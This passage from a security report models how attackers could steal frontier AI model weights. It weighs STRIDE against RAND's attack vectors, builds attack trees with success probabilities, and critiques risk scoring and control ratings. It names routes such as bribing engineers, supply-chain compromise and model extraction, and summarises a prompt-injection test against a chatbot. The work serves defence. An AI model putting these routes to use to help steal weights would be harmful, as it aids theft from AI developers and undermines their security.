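| E | The backup program gains the right to request decryption keys | A customer's request exploits a flaw and runs code with the server's rights | A build job gains the right to install programs on the cluster |

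Of these 18 threats, only disclosure at the checkpoint store and at the inference fleet would give an attacker the weights directly. The build pipeline never holds the weights, so disclosure there reveals a password instead. The other 15 threats matter mainly because they can help an attacker get closer to the weights or avoid being caught.

Kohnfelder and Garg described several of these connections in 1999. Spoofing or elevation of privilege can enable disclosure, elevation can enable tampering, and tampering with a security log makes it possible to deny what happened. In the example lab, an outsider could spoof a supplier to get a package into the pipeline. The package could tamper with the serving software, which already has permission to read the weights and could then disclose them. If the outsider also altered the logs, the lab might never learn which package was responsible.

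Denial of service could help a thief indirectly. RAND describes how advanced attackers might disrupt an important service, expecting staff to bypass some defences in their hurry to restore it, for instance by connecting a debugging device to a system that is supposed to stay isolated. The example lab's threat model leaves out sabotage, so the team keeps a denial-of-service threat only if the outage could help someone steal the weights.

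If the team grouped its threats by STRIDE category, the steps of a single theft would end up in different parts of the list. The team adds a column for what each threat would let the attacker do next, which it will need to join the threats into attack paths.

### RAND's 38 attack vectors

RAND's list of attack vectors starts from the theft of weights, whereas STRIDE starts from a diagram of any software system. RAND collected possible vectors from published work and its interviews with experts. It kept a vector if it found evidence of a successful real-world attack, if several experts testified to attacks that were not public, or if most of those who commented considered it new but likely. It left out attacks that are less likely to be part of a weight theft, such as poisoning a model's training data.

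RAND's list has 38 attack vectors in nine categories. The last two columns below are this report's comparison with STRIDE, not RAND's, and estimate how easily a team would find each category by going through a data-flow diagram one element at a time.

| RAND's category | Vectors | Closest letters | Fit with STRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Flaws with an available fix; reported flaws without a full fix; individual zero-days (flaws still unknown to the software's maker and the security community); direct access to zero-days at scale | T, E | Easy |
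| Compromising credentials (4) | Social engineering; guessing or cracking passwords; exposed credentials; expanding illegitimate access | S, E | Easy |
| Undermining access control (4) | Weak encryption or authentication; intentional backdoors; flaws in the code; secrets that undermine a protocol | S, T, E | Easy |
| Bypassing the main security system (3) | Wrong configuration; less secure copies; less secure ways of logging in | I, S | Partial |
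| AI-specific (5) | Flaws in machine-learning software and hardware; deliberate compromise of the machine-learning supply chain; prompts that trigger code; model extraction; distillation | T, I, E | Partial |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks (3) | Reaching isolated networks; side channels; eavesdropping and wiretaps | I | Partial |
| Physical access (7) | Direct access to sensitive systems; planted portable devices; devices in other locations; evading entry controls; breaking hardware protection; armed break-in; military takeover | I, T | Poor |
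| Supply chain (3) | Services and equipment; code and infrastructure in the codebase; vendors with access to information | S, T, I | Partial |
| Human intelligence (5) | Bribes and cooperation; extortion; placing a job candidate; leverage over the organisation; access that the organisation approves | I | Poor |

In this classification, 12 vectors fit STRIDE easily, 14 fit partly and 12 fit poorly, though another analyst could classify several of them differently. The vectors that fit easily involve breaking into software or getting past a login, the kinds of threat Microsoft designed STRIDE to identify.

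STRIDE can miss forgotten copies of the weights because the analyst applies its six letters only to elements in the drawing. Disclosure is the right letter for a thief reading an unprotected file, but applying the letters more carefully won't reveal a file that nobody has drawn. The workstation copy of the example lab's weights was missing from the drawing until somebody searched the drives. RAND gives examples from outside AI, including Uber, where attackers exploited less secure backups of the company's user databases.

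Bribery is hard to find for another reason. If one of the example lab's 25 training engineers takes money to copy a checkpoint, the engineer uses a real account and existing rights, so there is no spoofing or elevation of privilege. An analyst can classify the result as disclosure, but little would prompt the analyst to think of it, because every earlier step is permitted. Kohnfelder and Garg placed rogue administrators outside the six types and wrote that Microsoft's products could do very little to protect a system from one.

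They also wrote that most software security systems assume physical security. A data-flow diagram doesn't show doors, loading bays or repair technicians. Yet RAND points out that anyone can buy a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

Side channels are signals that a machine gives off unintentionally, such as variations in its power use, sound or radio emissions. They don't get drawn as data flows because nobody designed them to carry data. Many experts told RAND that side channels were too slow to leak a full set of weights, but an attacker could use one to obtain a decryption key, which is far smaller. A team that considers only whether side channels could leak the weights themselves could dismiss them too quickly.

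In model extraction, an attacker sends a model many requests and tries to calculate its weights from the answers, without breaking into any system. RAND reports that researchers had used ordinary API access to extract the embedding matrices (the parts that turn tokens into lists of numbers) of several OpenAI models, but experts disagreed over whether the method could yield a whole model. A team following the per-element procedure would consider what the flow of answers to customers could disclose, but if it had never heard of extraction, it would probably list only other customers' data and miss the weights.

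STRIDE works for sorting known threats, since almost all 38 vectors fit under one letter or another. How well it finds new ones depends on what is in the drawing and what the analysts already know. Shostack did not claim that the per-element list applied everywhere. He described it as focused on the kinds of problems for which Microsoft issues updates, so it was not designed for threats such as bribery.

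RAND's list has gaps too. It focuses on steps that bring the attacker closer to the weights, so it has no vector for erasing logs afterwards, which STRIDE covers under repudiation. RAND also assumes that capable attackers know methods that security experts do not, so a team that checks all 38 vectors still can't assume its list is complete.

### Versions of STRIDE for AI

Researchers have adapted STRIDE to AI systems, but they have mostly been interested in other attacks. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, give each letter a new meaning:

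| Letter | Meaning in STRIDE-AI |
|---|---|
| S | Imitating a trusted model's service, for example to collect users' prompts |
| T | Poisoning the training data or the model |
| R | Losing the records that connect an output to its source |
| I | Querying a model to reconstruct the data it learned from |
| D | Sending requests that waste computing power |
| E | Getting a model to ignore its safety training |

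None of these six definitions covers stealing the weights. Model stealing appears in the paper only in a list of attacks on the part of the system that stores and runs the model. The new meaning of elevation of privilege would be a particular problem for the example lab, because someone trying to steal the weights by gaining administrator rights on the training cluster needs elevation in the old sense and may have no reason to make the model misbehave.

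Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested their STRIDE-AI method on a single chatbot in an isolated environment. The chatbot ran on a small model, Llama-3-8b, and read emails from a fictional company's customers. The researchers tried 50 hostile prompts of five kinds three times each, and two reviewers judged the answers. The attacks succeeded 80% of the time at first, and 15% of the time after the chatbot's incoming text was cleaned and its standing instructions were tightened. These figures look rounded, because the paper gives a rate of exactly 85% for one kind of prompt, which is impossible with 30 attempts. The test measured whether two defences worked against prompts, not whether STRIDE-AI finds more threats than ordinary STRIDE. It also could not test protection of the model's weights, which Meta has released for anyone to download.

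*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) is a much broader survey of attacks on systems built around language models. The team narrowed 2,217 search results to 198 papers that propose attacks or defences. The review labels threats by whether they harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, which correspond to disclosure, tampering and denial of service in STRIDE. It also assigns each threat a severity level and applies a threat-modelling method to several ways of using a language model.

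The review's evidence comes from the literature, so it reflects what researchers have chosen to study. Its comparison of earlier surveys sorts the attacks they cover under five headings (jailbreaks, privacy, poisoning, disruption and flaws in applications), with none for model theft. Its opening discussion of confidentiality is mostly about personal or company data that a model might reveal in its answers. That is a sensible concern for a business that uses someone else's model, but the example lab could also have its model weights stolen.

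MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) as a counterpart to ATT&CK, its catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against ordinary computer systems. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz note that ATLAS has no steps for carrying out an assessment. RAND drew on both catalogues but did not adopt their structure, because it wanted to focus on weights and avoid extra terminology for readers outside the security industry.

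The example lab uses ATLAS as a reference. When the team suspects that an attacker could tamper with the serving software, it looks up relevant techniques and checks which could work on its machines. Starting from ATLAS would be less efficient, because the team would have to sort through attacks unrelated to stealing weights.

### How many threats STRIDE finds

Practitioners often report that the method is useful. Microsoft's *threat modeling from the front lines* (2012), based on about nine months of work with customers, recounts finding insecure design in every single engagement. That is encouraging, but it gives no idea of how many problems the threat models missed. Controlled studies have tried to find out, using two measures:

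precision = correct threats listed ÷ all threats listed

recall = correct threats listed ÷ all correct threats the team could have listed

A team with high precision wastes little time on false alarms. A team with high recall misses little.

Scandariato and colleagues ran the first such study with 57 final-year master's students in computer science. In the first two years of the study, 41 students in ten teams analysed a digital publishing system that had no security mechanisms. Two security experts compared each team's threats with the entries in Microsoft's threat trees that applied to the system. On average, a team found 21.1 correct threats, listed 4.9 incorrect ones and missed 38.7. In the third year, 16 students in four teams analysed a version with login and permission controls and did slightly worse.

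Tuma and Scandariato (*Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, 2018) tested the per-element and per-interaction variants of STRIDE against each other. They had 110 master's students analyse a home monitoring system in teams of about four. Mbaka and Tuma repeated the experiment with 45 students, nearly all in pairs, who had about two hours instead of four.

| Study and variant | Teams | Precision | Recall | Correct threats per hour |
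|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues, first two years, per element | 10 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 1.8 |
| Scandariato and colleagues, third year, per element | 4 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.5 |
| Tuma and Scandariato, per element | 14 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 4.35 |
| Tuma and Scandariato, per interaction | 13 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 3.27 |
| Mbaka and Tuma, per element | 12 | 0.40 | Not measured | 2.5 |
| Mbaka and Tuma, per interaction | 10 | 0.43 | Not measured | 3.57 |

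The rows are hard to compare across studies. Scandariato and colleagues measured recall against a catalogue of general threats, while Tuma and Scandariato wrote a separate answer key for each team's diagram. Mbaka and Tuma counted a threat as incorrect if the students left out its description, and one pair of students submitted 63 incorrect threats. The low precision in their study therefore partly reflects how well students followed instructions.

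Comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons between studies. In Tuma and Scandariato's experiment, the two variants differed significantly overall only in recall, which was higher for per element. Mbaka and Tuma did not measure recall, so they could not check that result. The choice of variant probably matters less than who does the analysis. In the first study, one team found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. Teams that spent more time did not find more threats.

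Scandariato and colleagues also found that the student teams missed more disclosure and denial-of-service threats than threats of any other type, apparently because so many applied that the teams were overwhelmed. Disclosure is the most important type for a lab guarding its weights to catch. The students also considered the method fairly easy and seemed unaware of how much they had overlooked, so a team's confidence in its list is poor evidence that the list is complete.

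All of these participants were students, and professionals who know their own systems may well do better. But the researchers could count a threat as missed only if they had thought of it themselves, so an attack that nobody in the study imagined did not lower the score. These attacks may matter most for a frontier lab facing the best state operations.

### What a second method adds

At a recall of 0.36, a team that lists 36 correct threats has missed about 64 others. That ratio may not hold at a real lab, but it shows why an empty cell in a STRIDE table means only that the team did not think of a threat there. Low recall is also a reason to tolerate a few false alarms, because someone can delete an incorrect threat in minutes, but a missing one never reaches the later stages of the analysis.

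Starting from what the attacker wants may help teams find more high-priority threats. *Finding security threats that matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues) compared STRIDE with a variant called eSTRIDE, using 15 participants from two automotive organisations, according to Tuma's preprint of the study. The STRIDE teams went through the diagram one element at a time, while the eSTRIDE teams first analysed the system's assets and then followed scenarios through it. Both approaches produced the same number of threats in a given time, but the eSTRIDE teams found twice as many high-priority ones. In an earlier single-case study (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019), the team using the risk-first method developed detailed attack scenarios, while the other team found more medium- and low-priority threats. With only two teams in each organisation, the difference could come from the people rather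 than the method. Still, a weight thief has a very specific goal, so a method that starts from the asset should suit the problem.

Using a second method also helps a lab estimate how many threats it has missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking the animals they catch, releasing them and counting how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose the example lab's first group lists 36 correct threats with STRIDE, and a second group, working independently and using RAND's vectors, lists 30. If 18 threats appear on both lists, the first group found 18 of the second group's 30, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all threats, the total is about 36 ÷ 0.6 = 60. Together the groups have listed 36 + 30 − 18 = 48 different threats, so roughly 12 remain unlisted.

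The calculation assumes that the two methods find threats independently. In practice, both groups will tend to find the obvious threats and miss the obscure ones. That inflates the overlap and makes the estimated total too low, so the lab treats 12 as a minimum. If both groups worked only from the same drawing, neither would notice a copy of the weights that the drawing left out.

The second group therefore goes through RAND's 38 vectors without the drawing, asking where each could occur in the lab. It includes people from facilities, recruitment and purchasing, who know things the security team does not. The facilities manager mentions that an outside technician takes failed disks away for repair. The recruiter says one contractor started work in the training team before anyone had finished checking their references. Neither person was in the drawing, so the team adds both, then goes back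 through the six letters for the parts of the system these two people can reach.

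## Joining threats into attack paths and estimating their chances

For each threat on its list, the example lab's team has noted what an attacker could do next. The team can follow these notes from one threat to another to build attack paths, which are sequences of steps that give an attacker the weights. It then has to estimate how likely each path is to succeed.

### Attack trees

An attack tree shows the different ways to reach a single goal. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses the example of a thief opening a safe. That goal goes at the top, with four ways to reach it below: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it is easy to open later. These are alternatives, so they form an OR node. An AND node contains steps that must all succeed. To overhear the combination, for example, the thief has to listen in on a conversation and get the owner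 to say the numbers.

The analyst gives each entry at the bottom of the tree a value and works upwards. If the values are costs, an AND node costs the sum of its steps, and an OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch. In Schneier's invented figures, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. Paying that person better might raise the price of a bribe to $80,000, but it would raise the cost of the cheapest attack only to $60,000, presumably because the thief would hire thugs to make threats instead.

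Schneier also drew a tree for PGP, a program that encrypts email. People worried about the length of its encryption keys, but an attacker could much more easily record a user's keystrokes or alter the program on the user's computer. The example lab would make the same mistake if it strengthened the encryption on its checkpoint store but left the decryption keys easy to reach.

The values also depend on the attacker. Schneier notes that bored graduate students are unlikely to try bribery or blackmail, whereas organised criminals are willing to go to jail. The lab therefore draws its tree for one attacker, an outside group in RAND's class OC3. *Attack Trees* (2014), a textbook chapter with the same title as Schneier's article, suggests using trees either to find threats or to organise those that another method has turned up. The lab already has its STRIDE list, so it does the latter:

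- Obtain a usable copy of the weights (OR)
  - Path A (AND): steal an employee's credentials, widen that access until it covers the checkpoint store and the decryption keys, and export a checkpoint
  - Path B (AND): recruit a training engineer, who exports a checkpoint
  - Path C (AND): get a malicious change into a software library that runs on the training cluster, and use it to export the weights

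Export appears in every path, so a tree has to repeat it each time. Other diagrams let several paths share a step. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013) surveys more than 30 methods based on directed acyclic graphs, which are networks of arrows with no loops. The methods include Bayesian networks, which can also represent how one event changes the chance of another. The example lab has only three short paths, so it can do the arithmetic by hand.

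### Multiplying the steps of a path

An AND node succeeds only if every step does, so the team multiplies the chances of the steps. Each chance has to be conditional, meaning that it assumes the attacker has already completed the earlier steps. With a vertical bar for "given", a path of three steps has this chance:

P(path) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2)

The team makes the following illustrative estimates for the lab as it stands, before it adds any controls.

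| Path | Getting in | Widening access | Export | Whole path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stolen credentials | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.315 |
| B: recruited insider | 0.3 | Not needed | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| C: compromised library | 0.3 | Not needed | 0.5 | 0.15 |

The export step is easier in path B because a training engineer knows which transfers are routine and when colleagues are likely to be watching, while an outsider has to guess. Path A starts with the easiest step, but it is only slightly more likely to succeed than path B because the attacker has two more obstacles to overcome.

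The team would get the wrong answer if it estimated each step's chance without assuming that the earlier steps had succeeded. Suppose half of all attacking groups are skilled and succeed at each of two steps 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 10% of the time. Each step succeeds 50% of the time across all groups, so multiplying the two rates gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. But the true chance of completing both steps is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41. Most of the groups that get past the first step are skilled, so the second step's conditional chance is 0.82. Choosing one class of attacker before estimating reduces this error, but some remains if the class is as broad as OC3.

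### Combining the paths

An attacker who tries all three paths fails only if every one of them fails. If the paths are independent, the team can multiply the chances of failure and subtract the result from 1:

1 − (1 − 0.315) × (1 − 0.27) × (1 − 0.15) = 1 − 0.685 × 0.73 × 0.85 = 0.575

The operation is therefore more likely than not to succeed, although each path has less than a one-in-three chance. Adding the three chances would give 0.735, which is too high because it counts an operation more than once if two of its paths would have worked.

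Independence is a strong assumption. A failed attempt on path A might alert the lab and ruin the other two. All three paths also depend on getting a very large file out, so if the lab's network would block one such transfer, it might well block them all. However the paths are related, the combined chance is at least 0.315, the chance of the best path, and at most 0.735, the sum of all three. These limits assume that the three estimates stay correct when the attacker tries all three paths.

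The estimates are also uncertain. If every step's chance were 0.1 lower, the combined figure would fall from 0.575 to 0.38, and if every one were 0.1 higher, it would rise to 0.76. The third decimal place in 0.575 is therefore useful only for checking the arithmetic. The tree leaves out any path that nobody has thought of, and including such paths could only raise the total.

The chance that one operation succeeds, if it happens, is 0.575. To get a yearly risk, the lab would also need to know how often such operations occur. If it estimated a 20% chance of one in the coming year, the chance of a theft through these paths would be 0.2 × 0.575 = 0.115.

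### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails may try again, and others may try too. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65. A lab that would accept a 10% chance of success for a single attempt might not accept it if it expected ten attempts.

Here too the answer depends on what the 10% means. Suppose the team thinks there is a 10% chance that the lab's login system has a certain flaw, and that anyone who tries will find and exploit the flaw if it exists. Ten attempts would then all succeed or all fail, and the chance of a theft would remain 10%. Real attempts probably fall between this case and full independence, because attackers face the same defences but differ in skill and luck. An attacker who learns from each failure could also do better than the independent calculation suggests.

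### RAND's feasibility scores

The example lab needs some basis for its estimates. The RAND study that defined the attacker classes, *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), also scored how feasible each of its 38 attack vectors is for each class. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80%, and 5 means more than 80%. These rows show how differently the vectors behave:

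| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Expanding illegitimate access | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Less secure copies of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Code and infrastructure in the codebase | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Direct access to zero-days at scale | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
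| Model extraction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Almost any attacker can use social engineering, but only states can realistically place a spy in a job. In the full table, 28 vectors score 1 for amateurs (OC1), and 20 score 5 for the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5). Nine vectors score 1 for every class up to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, although RAND gives the number as eight in its text.

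The scores come from RAND's 32 interviewees. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. The others were six government security specialists, six security experts from industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two insider-threat specialists. RAND first asked for estimates, then showed the experts its tentative scores and invited corrections, and finally held workshops where they could discuss the scores in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on the scores they thought were wrong.

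Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so RAND describes each score as a conceptual "center of mass" of their opinions, not a mathematical average. RAND disregarded claims that conflicted with known attacks. This procedure is good at catching obvious mistakes, but it can also bias opinions towards the tentative scores. RAND's table does not show how many people commented on each score or how much their opinions differed.

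RAND told the experts exactly what to estimate:

- The score is for a single operation.
- The victim is an average technology company with SL1 protections. If a vector consists of defeating a particular defence, the victim has that defence.
- An attack counts as a success if it directly helps the attacker steal the weights, even if further steps remain.
- The estimate covers whether the weakness exists, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would be willing to, given the cost and risk.
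- The score represents the actor in the class who is most capable of that particular attack.

The experts differed relatively little over attacks on software, credentials and access controls, but widely over physical access, supply chains, human intelligence, and unusual ways of reaching data or networks. They disagreed especially about side channels and direct access to zero-days at scale. They also agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about states. Most agreed that nobody knew how feasible the AI-specific attacks were. The example lab can therefore be more confident in the scores relevant to path A than in those for the bribery in path B or the supply-chain attack in path C.

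The scores for states may also be too low. Many national security experts told RAND that most of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. RAND also marked seven vectors, including social engineering and all five AI-specific ones, as likely to change very rapidly, so 2024 scores for these are already old.

### Why the scores cannot be multiplied

Converting RAND's scores into percentages and multiplying them along a path can count the same step twice. In path A, an attacker has to get some access before expanding it, and RAND's OC3 score for expanding illegitimate access already includes the chance of getting that initial access. Multiplying it by the OC3 score for social engineering would count the initial access again.

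Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of gaining a first foothold and, if they succeed, an 80% chance of expanding it. If there is no other way in, the chance of completing both steps is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The expansion vector's chance under RAND's definition is also 0.4, because it already includes the chance of gaining the foothold. Multiplying by 0.5 again counts the foothold twice and gives 0.2, half the correct figure.

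Other features of the scores make the result too high instead. The most capable OC3 actor for expanding access may be an employee, while the most capable for planting malicious code may be a crime syndicate. Multiplying their scores describes an attacker with the strengths of both, who may not exist. The scores also assume a weakly defended victim, so they are probably too high for a lab that has done more than SL1 requires. The upward and downward errors don't cancel out predictably, so the lab can't correct them with a single adjustment.

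RAND used the scores as a cut-off, assigning each protective measure to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the relevant vector. It then revised the lists with the experts. It also noted that scoring vectors in isolation leaves out attackers' ability to chain them creatively.

The example lab uses RAND's scores to check only the first step of each path, where no earlier step can be counted twice. Its 0.9 for stolen credentials is in the same range as RAND's 5 for social engineering. Its 0.3 for recruiting an insider is well below RAND's 4 for bribery, because RAND counts any bribe that brings the attacker closer to the weights, while path B needs one of the lab's 25 training engineers. Its 0.3 for the compromised library is lower than RAND's 4 because the malicious change has to reach a machine that holds decrypted weights. For every later step, the team has to make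 its own conditional estimate, such as how likely it is that 2 TB would get out before anyone stopped the transfer if an intruder could already read the checkpoint store.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used a different method in RAND's July 2026 follow-up on algorithmic insights. Twenty experts, ten of them in person, gave yes-or-no answers about each vector's feasibility and potential for mitigation. The researchers pooled the answers, converted them to a five-point scale, and compared attackers' scores with those for defences to find security levels that were too weak or too strong.

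Pooled votes can show how many experts agree that an attack is feasible, but agreement doesn't imply a high chance of success. If all 20 experts thought an attack would work 55% of the time and called that feasible, the vote would be unanimous.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report high scores for software supply-chain attacks across all classes of attacker, whereas the 2024 study gave amateurs only a 1. Such attacks may have become easier, but the differences in method and asset could also explain the higher scores. The experts also disagreed about advanced physical defences. Some with a background in conventional cybersecurity doubted that these were worth the cost, while most from the intelligence community considered them essential against states.

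### DREAD and CVSS

Security teams often use simpler scores that don't require attack paths. DREAD, a method from Microsoft, rates each threat on five factors, typically from 1 to 10, and averages the ratings. The factors are damage, reproducibility (how reliably the attack works), exploitability, affected users and discoverability.

Discoverability causes particular trouble. The Shostack + Friends Blog says it can go from 1 on Monday to 10 on Tuesday if someone publishes the flaw in between, which alone would raise a five-factor score from 5.5 to 7.3. The blog also says Microsoft repeatedly got conflicting rankings for the same bug and eventually switched to a "bug bar", which sets severity by type of bug. In a post on a Microsoft blog, LeBlanc separates damage, reliability and affected users, which stay fairly constant, from exploitability and discoverability, which depend on the situation.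 He considers discoverability a guess at best.

DREAD suits weight theft even less well. Paths A, B and C all end with the same stolen file, so the ratings for damage and affected users don't help rank them. DREAD also averages its ratings, so a high one can make up for a low one. If export were impossible, path A would fail however easy it was to steal credentials, but its average could still be high.

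The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. Its base score reflects how an attacker can reach the flaw, what access the attack needs, whether a user must help, and how much the attack harms confidentiality, integrity and availability. The lab can use CVSS to decide which flaws to repair first, but a score of 9 does not mean an attack has a 90% chance of success. CVSS also doesn't cover threats such as a bribed engineer. It rates flaws one at a time, although a modest flaw that connects the office network to the checkpoint store could matter more than a severe one on a machine with no path to the weights.

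### Likelihood times impact

The most familiar alternative is a risk matrix, a coloured grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. In STRIDE-AI, an adaptation of STRIDE to AI systems, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two ratings. A product of 20 or more is critical, 12 to 19 is high, 6 to 11 is medium, and 5 or less is low. They acknowledge that the scores rely heavily on the analyst's judgment, so two analysts may disagree.

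More seriously for weight theft, the scheme gives a likelihood of 1 to attacks that need significant resources and have no public tools, which describes many state operations. Even with the maximum impact of 5, such an attack scores 1 × 5 = 5, so the matrix would put a foreign intelligence service's theft of a frontier model in its lowest category, low risk.

The matrix also provides no way to combine paths. If the example lab used RAND's percentage bands for likelihood, paths A and B would rate 2 and path C would rate 1. With an impact of 5, they would score 10, 10 and 5, which makes two medium risks and one low. But their combined chance of 0.575 would rate 3 for likelihood and score 15, a high overall risk that a manager looking only at the three coloured squares would miss.

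Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, notes that risk matrices had spread widely with little rigorous research into whether they improved decisions. He shows that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, for instance fewer than 10%. A matrix can also give very different risks the same rating, which he calls range compression. RAND's lowest band, for example, covers both a 1% chance and a 19% chance.

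A risk matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose likelihood and impact both run from 0 to 1, and the matrix rates a risk medium if exactly one of them is above 0.5 and low if neither is. A risk with a likelihood of 0.15 and an impact of 0.6 is rated medium, with an expected loss (likelihood times impact) of 0.09. A risk with a likelihood of 0.4 and an impact of 0.35 is rated low, although its expected loss is 0.14.

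In this example, likelihood and impact add up to 0.75 for both risks, so one falls as the other rises. If that were true of every risk on the list, the matrix would put any two risks with different ratings in the wrong order. Ranking at random would then be better than using the matrix, as the blog Eight to Late (2009) explains. A frontier lab's risks may well follow a similar pattern, since amateurs constantly probe systems of little value, while operations that could steal an unreleased model are rare.

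Other problems come from the people who fill in the matrix. JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, describes a review of 30 papers that used risk matrices and recommended them as best practice. The flaws it lists include people's tendency to avoid the ends of a scale (centering bias) and their different interpretations of words such as "likely" (category-definition bias).

Julian Talbot (2018) defends matrices, accepting that they can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use them but finding them very effective for getting timely results from a workshop and presenting complex risks concisely. In a reply to Cox, he also criticises Cox's example of a table for rating consequences as poor. Better definitions would help people use the same words in the same way, but a single band could still cover both 1% and 19%.

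*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) observes that people favour risk matrices most when they have little or no data. Weight theft is such a case, and the example lab's probabilities are also guesses. But a colleague can question the assumptions behind a guess of 0.5 for export, and a test can prove it wrong, whereas "medium" is compatible with almost any outcome.

A rough ranking is still useful early on, when the team has dozens of threats and can't work out a path for each. The lab uses a matrix in its first workshop to decide which threats to examine first, but any threat that could end in the loss of the weights goes into the attack tree, even if the matrix rates it low.

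## Scoring how well controls work

The example lab's estimates for paths A, B and C describe the lab before it adds any controls. The team now has to work out how much each control it is considering would lower those chances. One candidate is a transfer limit, a device that blocks unusually large movements of data out of the data centre.

### Present, working and effective

Anyone can check whether the lab has a transfer limit by looking in the data centre. Checking whether it runs as designed takes more work. The team might learn that the device enforcing the limit watches only nine of the data centre's ten network exits, and that engineers switched it off for 25 days last year while they moved checkpoints. Even a device that runs as designed might not stop the attacker on path A, an outside group with a training engineer's credentials and several months to study the network.

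NIST, the American standards institute, drew similar distinctions in the 2014 edition of SP 800-53A, its guide to assessing security controls. It told assessors to gather evidence that controls were "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". NIST (2022) replaced that edition with Revision 5, which keeps these distinctions.

Lists of controls often cover only whether a control is present. A RAND table of 19 controls for model weights lists the threats each one addresses and a reason for including it, but doesn't estimate how well it works. The table recommends regular backups because they help prevent theft and allow recovery. Recovery is a good reason to keep backups, but each backup is also another copy that a thief could find. If the example lab scored backups only on how much they reduce theft, the score could be negative.

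### Three existing scales

*Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) adapts NIST's SP 800-53A procedures for organisations outside the federal government that hold sensitive government information. The assessor breaks each requirement into short statements and checks them by examining documents and settings, interviewing staff, or testing. The finding is either "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". "Other than satisfied" can also mean that the assessor could not get enough information, so it doesn't always indicate a weakness.

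One statement is that the organisation has defined who may hold accounts with special rights, and another is that only those people hold them. The organisation writes the definition itself, so if the example lab allowed all 60 of its researchers to hold such accounts, it would satisfy both statements as long as nobody else held one. The finding would not show that a criminal group then had 60 people whose credentials it could try to steal.

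The *Scoring Rubric* from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense explains how assessors rate the security features of products such as Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services against the attack techniques in ATT&CK. They give separate ratings of minimal, partial or significant for protection, detection and response. To rate significant for protection, a feature must cover most of the ways attackers use a technique and work in real time or close to it. A feature that runs every few hours or days rates partial at best. For detection, a significant rating also requires few false alarms and few misses.

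Response ratings depend on what a feature does after an attack succeeds. A feature rates minimal if it gives an analyst useful information, partial if it contains the incident, and significant if it removes the threat. That order suits an infected office computer better than the theft of weights. Disabling an engineer's account halfway through an export could save the weights, but it rates only partial. Deleting the intruder's software rates higher, at significant, even though it doesn't help once the weights have been stolen.

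Each rating also covers different versions of a technique together. A feature that protects very well against one version but not against most of the others is rated minimal, even if the lab's most likely attacker would use that one version. Assessors often decide for themselves how far the gaps should lower a rating.

The FAIR Institute's *FAIR Controls Analytics Model (FAIR-CAM)* (2025) comes closest to what the example lab needs. It evaluates a control by its capability (how well it can do its job), coverage and reliability. It also sorts controls by how they affect losses. Some, such as encryption, affect losses directly. Others keep those controls working, as when an audit shortens the time a transfer limit can stay broken. A third group, including policies and training, helps people make better decisions.

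FAIR-CAM gives each function its own unit. For example, it measures resistance to attack as a percentage and response speed as a length of time. The user has to supply the figures.

| Scale | Possible results | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53A | Satisfied, other than satisfied | Whether a control meets a written requirement | Whether meeting the requirement would stop a given attacker |
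| MITRE's ratings | Minimal, partial, significant | How well a product's feature counters a known technique | How well the lab runs it, and how techniques join into paths |
| FAIR-CAM | Percentages, times, sums of money | How much a control changes the frequency or size of losses | The figures for any particular lab and attacker |

### A simple score

The example lab uses a simplified version of FAIR-CAM's three attributes:

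control score = coverage × strength × share of time working

Coverage is the share of the relevant places that the control protects. Strength is the share of otherwise successful attacks that it stops where it is present and working. If all three factors are 0.9, the score is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73, so the control still lets through more than a quarter of the attacks even though each factor is high.

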